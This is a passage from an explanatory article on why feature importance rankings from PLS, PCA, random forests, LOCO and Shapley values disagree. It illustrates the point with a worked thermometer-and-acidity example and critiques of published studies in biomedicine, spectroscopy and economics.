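In cohort B, the two highest features on the VIP list have masses of 338.344 and 360.326, and they rank sixth and first, respectively, in the random forest. These masses fit erucamide, a lubricant used in many plastics, with either a hydrogen or a sodium ion attached. If both are erucamide, two of the 12 shared features are the same molecule counted twice, and it may have come from the sample tubes. Mass alone cannot identify a compound, and Zetes and colleagues treat all their identifications as provisional. But agreement between the two methods does not rule out contamination, because both used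 the same measurements.

Zetes and colleagues also trained two other types of classifier on each list of 25. In cohort A, the VIP list gave accuracies of 86% and 90%, and the forest's list gave 85% and 83%. In cohort B, the forest's list did better, with 98% and 93% compared with 95% and 87%. Each test set contained only 10 or 15 women, and always predicting cancer would be right about 70% of the time. The forest's list was an average over six splits of the data, so data from most of the women in any one test set had influenced the choice of features.

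These results suggest that two quite different lists of features can predict about equally well, which is common when many features carry similar information. They don't show that the shared features are the reliable ones. Zetes and colleagues could have tested this by comparing a model that used only the ten shared features with models that used ten of the unshared ones, preferably on new patients.

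Wu and colleagues compared how well boosted trees predicted from different sets of wavelengths. The 984 shared wavelengths gave an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the 4,057 wavelengths with a VIP score of at least 0.8. They did not test the two lists they intersected separately, so it isn't clear that the intersection caused the improvement. A stricter intersection gave an R² of 0.89. The difference between 0.89 and 0.91 is no larger than the effect of changing the boosted trees' settings, which moved the R² for the same 984 wavelengths between 0.88 and 0.92. Wu and colleagues also used the test samples to choose how to preprocess the spectra, so these figures are probably optimistic.

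### Correlated groups in real rankings

Correlation may have caused some of the disagreement in the breast cancer lists. Features with masses close to 457.36, 496.43, 501.38 and 540.45 appear in both cohorts, but all four are only on the forest's list in cohort A and only on the VIP list in cohort B.

These features are probably chemically related. Two pairs differ by 44.03, the mass of one link in the chain molecules found in many detergents, and another pair differs by exactly the amount expected when a sodium ion replaces an ammonium ion on the same molecule. Four more features on the forest's list in cohort A fit the same spacing, as does one more on the VIP list in cohort B. Features like these would rise and fall together, so a method that ranks one highly would tend to rank several highly. That would make the lists look more different than they are, because one disagreement about a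 group would count as many disagreements about features. Zetes and colleagues did not publish the correlations between features, so this explanation remains untested.

In the Singapore data, the two methods agree that trade matters but divide the credit very differently:

| Indicator | VIP score | Forest importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air cargo loaded | 2.060 | 0.217 |
| Merchandise imports | 1.918 | 0.064 |
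| Merchandise re-exports | 1.796 | 0.036 |
| Merchandise exports | 1.728 | 0.021 |

The four VIP scores are nearly equal, and even after squaring, the highest is only 1.4 times the lowest. The forest, in contrast, gives air cargo about ten times the importance of exports. Masking would produce this pattern if the four indicators were strongly correlated and air cargo were slightly more useful than the others. Boosted trees on the same data give more even importance scores, from 0.097 for air cargo to 0.044 for exports.

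The forest's scores were also unstable. The 95% interval for air cargo's forest importance was 0.431 wide, about twice the score, while the interval for its VIP score was 0.481 wide, less than a quarter of the score. Between the periods before and after the COVID-19 crisis, air cargo's forest importance rose from 0.093 to 0.405, while its VIP score fell from 2.21 to 1.89. These shifts may reflect a real change in the economy, but a forest can also switch from one correlated input to another after a small change in the data. Attolico tuned the models for accuracy and did not vary mtry to see how the importance scores responded.

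A similar contrast appears in spectra of body fluids. Poggi, Meckler and colleagues (2026) shone light through fluid from surgical drains and urinary catheters and tried to predict laboratory test results, as reported in *From Flow to Feature Using a Proof-of-Concept Spectral-Driven Machine Learning Approach*. Each sample had 864 inputs, from 288 wavelengths along each of three light paths. They predicted 14 laboratory markers for the drainage fluid, using 454 samples from 181 patients.

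The forest and PLS predicted equally well on average, each with a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.37, where 1 means perfect predictions and about 0 means guessing. They could differ a lot on individual markers. PLS was better for total protein (0.61 against 0.48), and the forest was better for the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase (0.70 against 0.47).

Poggi and colleagues ranked the wavelengths by adding up the scores from the three light paths, which avoids dividing a wavelength's importance among three separate scores. Both methods picked out a region near 400 nanometres for haemoglobin, which absorbs light strongly there. For bilirubin, the forest's importance scores had distinct peaks near 470 and 570 nanometres, which were less clear in the PLS coefficients. In general, the forest's importance was concentrated on a few wavelengths, while the PLS coefficients were spread over many.

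Correlation between neighbouring wavelengths could explain this, but so could too many PLS components, which would make the coefficients noisy and scatter importance over the spectrum. Poggi and colleagues tried up to 50 components and chose the number that scored best on the training data. They did not test which explanation was right by varying the number of components or mtry, and they advise against comparing the two sets of scores one to one.

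### Tests with known answers

In real data, nobody knows the correct ranking, so a disagreement does not show which method is wrong. *Beyond Feature Importance* avoids this problem by planting patterns in artificial data. Each of its 120 datasets has 500 rows and between 10 and 100 inputs, of which two to four follow a pattern in 80% of the rows. For example, these inputs might be correlated or have unusually high values.

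For every pattern, the forest's permutation importance put most of the planted inputs at the top of its ranking, with averages between 88% and 100%. For PCA, the average ranged from 5% to 100% and fell as the number of irrelevant inputs grew. But the two methods had different tasks. The forest used labels to learn to distinguish rows with one pattern from rows with other patterns, while PCA had no labels and could only find inputs that varied together.

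PCA was at its best when the pattern was a positive correlation. The table shows the margin, which is the lowest score among the planted inputs minus the highest score among the others:

| Positively correlated inputs | Forest margin | PCA margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.060 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

The two columns are on different scales, but their trends can be compared. The forest's margin almost vanished as the group grew from two inputs to four, while PCA's hardly changed. Dilution would cause such a fall in permutation importance. For unusually high values, the forest's margin also fell, from 0.30 with two inputs to 0.03 with three. The paper did not refit the forest without some of the inputs, which would have tested the dilution explanation directly.

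In the same study, PCA ranked 80% of the planted inputs at the top when pairs of inputs had unusually high values, but only 5% when they had unusually low values. Flipping the sign of a column's values changes only the sign of its loading, so PCA should do equally well in both cases. The 5% figure is therefore poor evidence against PCA, because either the simulated low values had a different spread from the high ones or the ranking depended on the signs of the loadings.

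Simulations, where the correct answer is known, show that a forest's ranking can also be wrong. *Enhancing Variable Importance in Random Forests* (2024) reports a simulation in which the usual forest importance put a relevant input first in only about half of the runs. A single tree almost never did, and the paper's own method, based on sensitivity analysis, did so in almost 80%. Conditional permutation importance and Sobol-MDA also ranked the inputs correctly. In another scenario, however, the single tree, the ordinary forest, conditional permutation importance and Sobol-MDA all put the same wrong input first in every run.

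## Reading a feature ranking as an explanation

Someone who sees an input at the top of a ranking may want to know how much the fitted model relies on it, how much worse prediction would be without it, or whether it is associated with the outcome at all. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) illustrate the difference with a doctor who measures several biomarkers to understand a disease. The doctor may ask which biomarkers are associated with the disease, which are needed to predict it as well as possible, and whether a few others could replace a particular one. Ewald and colleagues point out that a single score can reveal at most one of these kinds of association.

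The answers differ in the example with five thermometers (A1 to A5), one acidity reading (B) and six irrelevant gauges (N1 to N6):

| Question | Score | Each A input | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much does the best predictor rely on it? | Permutation importance | 0.034 | 0.50 |
| How much worse would prediction be without it? | Drop-and-refit importance (LOCO) | 0.002 | 0.25 |
| How strongly is it associated with Y? | Correlation with Y | 0.60 | 0.50 |

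Most other scores fit one of these rows. The coefficients of standardised inputs show what a linear model relies on, conditional permutation importance is close to LOCO, and the weights of the first PLS component follow the inputs' correlations with the outcome. MDI and VIP scores are harder to assign to one row because a tree's first splits and a PLS model's first component mostly reflect association with the outcome, while later splits and components reflect what an input adds to those already used.

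PCA loadings don't belong in the table, because PCA uses no outcome and makes no predictions. A loading can help explain a prediction only if a model uses the component, and then the model's coefficient for that component matters too. In the example, the coefficient for the gauges' component is zero.

An input can have a high permutation importance without being related to the outcome. Ewald and colleagues prove this with two identical inputs, X1 and X2, an outcome Y unrelated to both, and a model that predicts X1 − X2. Before shuffling, the inputs cancel, so the model predicts zero and its average squared error is the variance of Y, which is 1. Shuffling X1 stops the inputs from cancelling and raises the error to 3, so X1 has an importance of 2. The model is artificial, but regressions with many correlated inputs and few rows often give nearly identical inputs large coefficients of opposite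 sign.

A feature can also affect the outcome and still score zero. It can change how much the outcome varies without changing the average outcome, in which case it doesn't help a model that predicts averages.

### Two rankings from one model

Comparing VIP scores from PLS with permutation importance from a forest changes both the model and the score. Changing the score alone can reverse a ranking, as it does in the example's one-component PLS model. VIP ranks each thermometer above B (1.45 versus 1.21), while permutation importance ranks B above each thermometer (0.120 versus 0.023). The same PLS model produces both rankings, so seeing the first for PLS and the second for a forest would not show that the two models had learned different things.

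Ewald and colleagues show the same problem in real data. They trained one forest to predict daily bike rentals from 12 inputs, using 731 days of data, and it explained 90% of the variance in the test data. Permutation importance and LOCO had four of their top six inputs in common (temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011) but ranked them differently.

### Tracing a disagreement to its cause

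It makes sense to compare the models' accuracy on held-out rows first. An inaccurate model's ranking may leave out an input simply because the model failed to use it. If a forest explains 60% of the variance and PLS only 49%, the forest probably fits a pattern that PLS doesn't, and their rankings should differ. If adding PLS components doesn't close the gap, the analyst can add squared and product columns to test for curved effects and interactions.

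Two equally accurate models can still produce different rankings by chance, so the next step is to refit both on many random subsets of the rows. In a table of 200 rows, sampling noise would put B above A1 in about 9% of one-component PLS models, although A1 has the higher true correlation with Y. With 1,000 rows, this would almost never happen. If the forest's ranking differs between refits as much as it differs from the PLS ranking, the disagreement between the two methods may be due to chance.

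Refitting also changes what the score describes. The paper on *xplainfi* distinguishes an input's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the learning method, which might build a different model from another sample. It cites recommendations of 10 to 15 resamples for permutation importance, or 25 that each use 90% of the rows for training. Because the resamples overlap, their results vary less than results from new data would, so the package corrects its confidence intervals.

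After that, the analyst should calculate the same score for both models. Permutation importance is convenient because it needs only predictions, so it works for a forest, for PLS and for a regression on PCA components. These are the results for three linear models of the example:

| Model | Variance of Y explained | One A input shuffled | B shuffled | All A inputs shuffled together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
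| PCA regression, two components | 39% | 0.034 | 0 | 0.78 |
| PLS, one component | 49% | 0.023 | 0.120 | 0.87 |
| PLS, two components (the best linear predictor) | 64% | 0.034 | 0.500 | 0.78 |

The models use temperature in almost the same way and differ mainly in how much they use acidity. Both PLS models rank B first among the single inputs, so the first model's VIP ranking and the second's permutation ranking disagreed because they used different scores. PCA regression still ranks B last, which is a real difference between the models, and its lower accuracy shows that it fails to capture something.

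Altmann found that different models ranked inputs differently even when the same score was used. Four inputs affected the outcome, one with a coefficient of 1.2 and the others with a coefficient of 1. Two of the weaker inputs were correlated. When that correlation was high, permutation importance in a forest ranked this pair above the input with the largest coefficient. A linear regression and a support vector machine (a method that can also fit curved relations) both ranked that input first. All three models predicted well, but the forest was the least accurate, as expected, because it has to approximate a straight line with steps.

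If the models still disagree, the analyst can vary mtry in the forest and the number of components in PLS. Comparing the rankings is informative when the settings have nearly the same accuracy. If the ranking changes between such settings, as can happen with mtry, there is no reason in the data to prefer either ranking, and a report should include both. In the example, going from one PLS component to two reverses the VIP ranking, but it also raises the explained variance from 49% to 64%, which is a good reason to prefer the second ranking.

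Finally, the analyst should score correlated inputs as a group by shuffling their columns together, so that each row receives all five temperatures from one other row. In the best linear predictor, the A inputs score 0.78 together and B scores 0.50, so temperature outranks acidity even though B outranks each individual thermometer.

The group score is also much less sensitive to the number of copies. Going from one thermometer to ten raises the group score from 0.72 to 0.79, while each thermometer's own score falls from 0.72 to 0.009. Shuffling the features in a group together avoids impossible combinations of their values. In the bike data, Altmann recommends shuffling the day of the week together with the column that marks working days, because shuffling only one of them can mark an ordinary Wednesday as a day off.

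Drop-and-refit importance can also be computed for a group of features. Removing all five thermometers lowers the explained variance by 0.39, compared with 0.25 for removing B, so losing all temperature information would worsen the predictions more than losing the acidity reading.

Altmann also tested the effect of copying a feature, using data on Boston house prices. Each importance score is the error after shuffling divided by the error before. In a forest, the share of lower-status residents in an area had the highest score, 4.3. After Altmann added an exact copy of that column, the original and the copy each scored about 2.4, and the number of rooms ranked first. Identical columns are easy to group, but real inputs are rarely so clear-cut, and the analyst has to choose how strong a correlation justifies a group.

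### A correction for correlated inputs

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, proposed removing an input's substitutes before measuring its importance. Their first method scores an input X in four steps:

1. Find the inputs that are correlated with X when the outcome is held fixed.
2. Remove those inputs from the table.
3. Train one forest with X and another without it.
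4. Use the difference in accuracy as the importance of X.

Their second method clusters all the inputs into separate groups, then removes the other members of X's group. Both methods delete columns instead of shuffling them. Zhou and colleagues found that shuffling a single column before training had nearly the same effect as deleting it. In one dataset, though, shuffling three or more columns reduced accuracy noticeably more than deleting them, because some draws then contained only noise.

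They tested both methods on public classification datasets. In data on 303 heart patients, age and sex scored close to zero in an ordinary forest and much higher after either correction. In data on 579 liver patients, the first method raised the score of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase from near zero. The second method left the score near zero because the clustering had put the enzyme in a group of its own, although it was correlated with one of the bilirubin measurements. In a dataset of wheat seeds, the only input uncorrelated with the others kept the same score under both methods, as it should.

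Zhou and colleagues judged the corrected scores by whether they fitted medical and other background knowledge, and ran no simulations with known answers. Background knowledge is a weak test. Age matters for heart disease, but a forest may not need it if it already has the patient's maximum heart rate and the number of major vessels visible on an X-ray, the two inputs that the first method removed when scoring age. Zhou and colleagues call such low scores "a significant discrepancy from the truth", but a low score may correctly show that the forest can do without the input.

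The corrected score is closer to a measure of association. With the other four thermometers removed, A1 adds 0.36 to the explained variance of Y and ranks above B, which adds 0.25. But an input with no effect of its own can also score highly. In the simulation design of Strobl and colleagues, X4 has a coefficient of zero and a correlation of 0.78 with Y. If the three inputs correlated with it were removed, X4 would add 61% to the explained variance, compared with 13% for X5, which has a large effect.

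Holding the outcome fixed can also create correlations between unrelated inputs. In the 12-input example, A1 and B are uncorrelated, but among batches with the same yield their correlation is −0.43. Yield tends to rise with both temperature and acidity, so a hot batch with only an average yield was probably low in acidity. A sensitive version of the first method would therefore treat B as a substitute for A1 and remove it. Zhou and colleagues don't give a numerical threshold for counting inputs as correlated.

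### Explaining components instead of inputs

A second proposal from 2026, *SHAPCA* (Zhang, Rossberg and colleagues), builds the grouping into the model. It condensed each spectrum in a dataset into ten sparse PCA components and trained a classifier on them. It then used SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, to divide each prediction among the components, and divided each component's credit among the wavelengths in proportion to their absolute loadings. The PCA loadings are part of the explanation here because the classifier used the components to make its predictions.

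Zhang and colleagues tested this on two of the three classes in a dataset of 484 cheek-tissue spectra (healthy tissue and potentially malignant lesions), and on 5,215 spectra of bone, muscle and other materials found in orthopaedic surgery. They trained five models on different parts of the data and compared their explanations of the same spectra. In the last two columns below, 1 means that the explanations have identical patterns and 0 means that they are unrelated:

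| Data and classifier | Accuracy, original inputs | Accuracy, components | Similarity, ordinary SHAP | Similarity, SHAPCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheek tissue, forest | 74.0% | 72.3% | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Cheek tissue, support vector machine | 75.7% | 68.1% | −0.07 | 0.24 |
| Orthopaedic materials, forest | 94.5% | 93.6% | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Orthopaedic materials, support vector machine | 99.3% | 97.2% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

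Explanations became more stable and accuracy fell in every row, although the paper's introduction describes accuracy as maintained or improved. The loss of accuracy was small for forests. On the orthopaedic materials dataset, the support vector machine trained on the original inputs was the most accurate classifier but had the least stable explanations.

The largest gain was for bone cement. When Zhang and colleagues averaged the explanations over all spectra that a forest classified as cement, the similarity between models rose from 0.33 to 0.97. Cement looks so unlike living tissue that many parts of the spectrum can identify it. Forests trained on the original wavelengths could therefore rely on different wavelengths and still make the same predictions.

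A stable explanation can still be wrong. If the components hardly change between refits, their loadings will divide credit among the wavelengths in the same way each time, whether or not each wavelength matters. In the 12-input example, SHAPCA with ordinary PCA would divide the credit for temperature equally among the five thermometers, even if only one of them affected the yield. SHAPCA also explains the classifier trained on components, so its results do not apply to a forest already trained on the original inputs.

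### Inputs that cancel noise

An input can improve predictions without being associated with the outcome. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels that record brain activity. The first, x1, contains the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The second, x2, contains only the disturbance. The best predictor of the signal, Y, is x1 − x2, which recovers Y exactly. This predictor gives both channels coefficients of equal size, although x2 is not associated with Y.

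If the signal and the disturbance are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the scores are:

| Score | x1 | x2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with Y | 0.71 | 0 |
| VIP, one component | 1.41 | 0 |
| VIP, two components | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Permutation importance in the best predictor | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| LOCO | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Correlation and one-component VIP give x2 no importance, while two-component VIP ranks it level with x1. All of these scores are correct. Prediction does need x2, because without it the best linear predictor would explain only half of the variance of Y.

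The channel that looks useless can even receive the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the first channel's correlation with the class is 0.83 and the second's is 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The same weights are fine for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals, because only accurate prediction matters there.

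Their remedy for linear models with one output is to interpret the covariance between each input and the model's prediction instead of the weights. This covariance is zero for x2. In a least-squares model, these covariances rank the inputs in the same order as the first PLS weights. The 2026 brain-imaging study *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applied this method to the connections between brain regions and averaged the results over 40 splits of the data.

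The remedy measures only association, so an engineer who removed the x2 sensor because its covariance was zero would lose half of the explained variance. Haufe and colleagues also note that non-linear models are just as hard to interpret, so a forest may also give an input high importance because it helps cancel noise.

### The model or the data

A related dispute concerns Shapley values for single predictions. To calculate them, we imagine learning the inputs one at a time and record how much each new value changes the expected prediction. An input's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. The dispute is about what to assume for the inputs we have not yet learned. The interventional version draws their values from the whole table, regardless of what we already know. The observational version uses values that are typical given what we know.

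Suppose a table contains readings from only two thermometers, A1 and A2, with a correlation of 0.9, and a model predicts yield as 0.6 × A1. In one row, both readings are one standard deviation above average, so the prediction is 0.6. The interventional version gives A1 the whole 0.6. In the observational version, learning A2 first raises the expected value of A1 to 0.9 and the expected prediction to 0.54. Averaging over both orders gives A1 0.33 and A2 0.27, although the model never uses A2.

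Critics of the observational version object that it gives credit to inputs the model doesn't use. Critics of the interventional version object that it evaluates the model on impossible combinations of values, as ordinary shuffling does. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the purpose.

Their first case was a bank that turns down loan applicants. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. To understand a rejection based on this model, an applicant needs to know which inputs the model actually uses.

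The second case was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to drugs. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response from 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one input from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to relevant genes that the lasso had left out when it selected a correlated gene instead.

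Switching to an elastic net, a regression that tends to share coefficients among correlated inputs, made the interventional version of the score do about as well as the observational one. Fitting and tuning the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. PLS also shares weight among correlated inputs, so even its plain coefficients may be better than a sparse model's for a search like this one.

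*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way to assign credit, based on why the inputs are correlated. The causal values match the interventional ones if a hidden common cause links two inputs, and the observational ones if the inputs influence each other in both directions. The analyst therefore has to assume a causal structure, which the data usually cannot confirm.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy and compares both versions on four prediction tasks from US census data. It also classifies several earlier papers the opposite way from Chen and colleagues, so readers should check which calculation a study used rather than rely on the name.

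### Equally good models that use different inputs

Even a perfect explanation of one model may be little help in understanding another. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) uses the term "model reliance" instead of "importance" to make clear that the score describes how much a prediction model depends on an input. It proposes studying a whole class of models to see how much reliance varies among those that predict well.

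The 12-input example shows why this helps. One model predicts yield from A1 and B, and another from A2 and B. Each explains 61% of the variance, close to the maximum of 64%. Shuffling A1 raises the first model's error by 0.72 and leaves the second model's error unchanged. Among all linear models that explain at least 61%, the permutation importance of A1 ranges from 0 to 0.72, and that of B from 0.32 to 0.68.

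These ranges support a firmer conclusion than any single ranking. Every good linear model must use B, but it can leave out A1. It also needs at least one of the five thermometers, because without them it can explain at most 25% of the variance. But the ranges depend on the chosen class of models and on how much accuracy the analyst will give up, and they are hard to calculate for forests. Refitting on resamples is easier, though it shows only the models that the algorithm happens to produce.

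### The disagreement problem

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) examined how practitioners deal with conflicting explanations of the same model. Of the data scientists interviewed, 84% said they encountered such conflicts in their daily work. The paper formally defined disagreement and measured how often it occurs, but did not explain why it occurs or how to tell which explanations are reliable. According to Ewald and colleagues, participants mostly chose between methods for superficial reasons, such as the year of publication or whether the result matched their intuition.

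One response is to train models whose explanations agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, which lets the developer decide how much disagreement to allow. In the 12-input example, the engineer can do a crude version of this by deleting four thermometers. VIP, permutation importance and LOCO then all rank the remaining thermometer above B, and the explained variance falls only from 64% to 61%.

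That may be a good trade for someone who needs a simple model. But the agreement comes from changing the model, so it does not show which explanation of the original model was right. Ewald and colleagues instead work out what each score can reveal about the data. On their account, permutation importance and LOCO may disagree about the bike forest because they measure different things, and the analyst should choose between them based on the question they want to answer.

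### Why agreement does not prove a cause

Suppose an active catalyst raises a reactor's yield and also heats the tank. The temperature readings would predict yield, and a forest and a PLS model could both rank them highly in every resample. Yet warming the tank with an electric heater might not raise the yield. The data show only that high temperatures and high yields occur together, so a third method trained on the same data would be no better able to identify the catalyst as the cause.

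In their leukaemia experiment, Chen and colleagues recovered genes that caused the outcome, but they had simulated the outcome from those genes, so no hidden factor could affect both, as one might in real data. In their loan experiment, changing an input lowered the model's predicted risk, but an applicant who made the same change in real life would not necessarily become more likely to repay.

Rankings can still help the engineer decide what to test. If the temperature features matter as a group in every accurate model, the engineer has a good reason to run some batches hotter and others cooler, in random order and with the same catalyst, and compare the yields.
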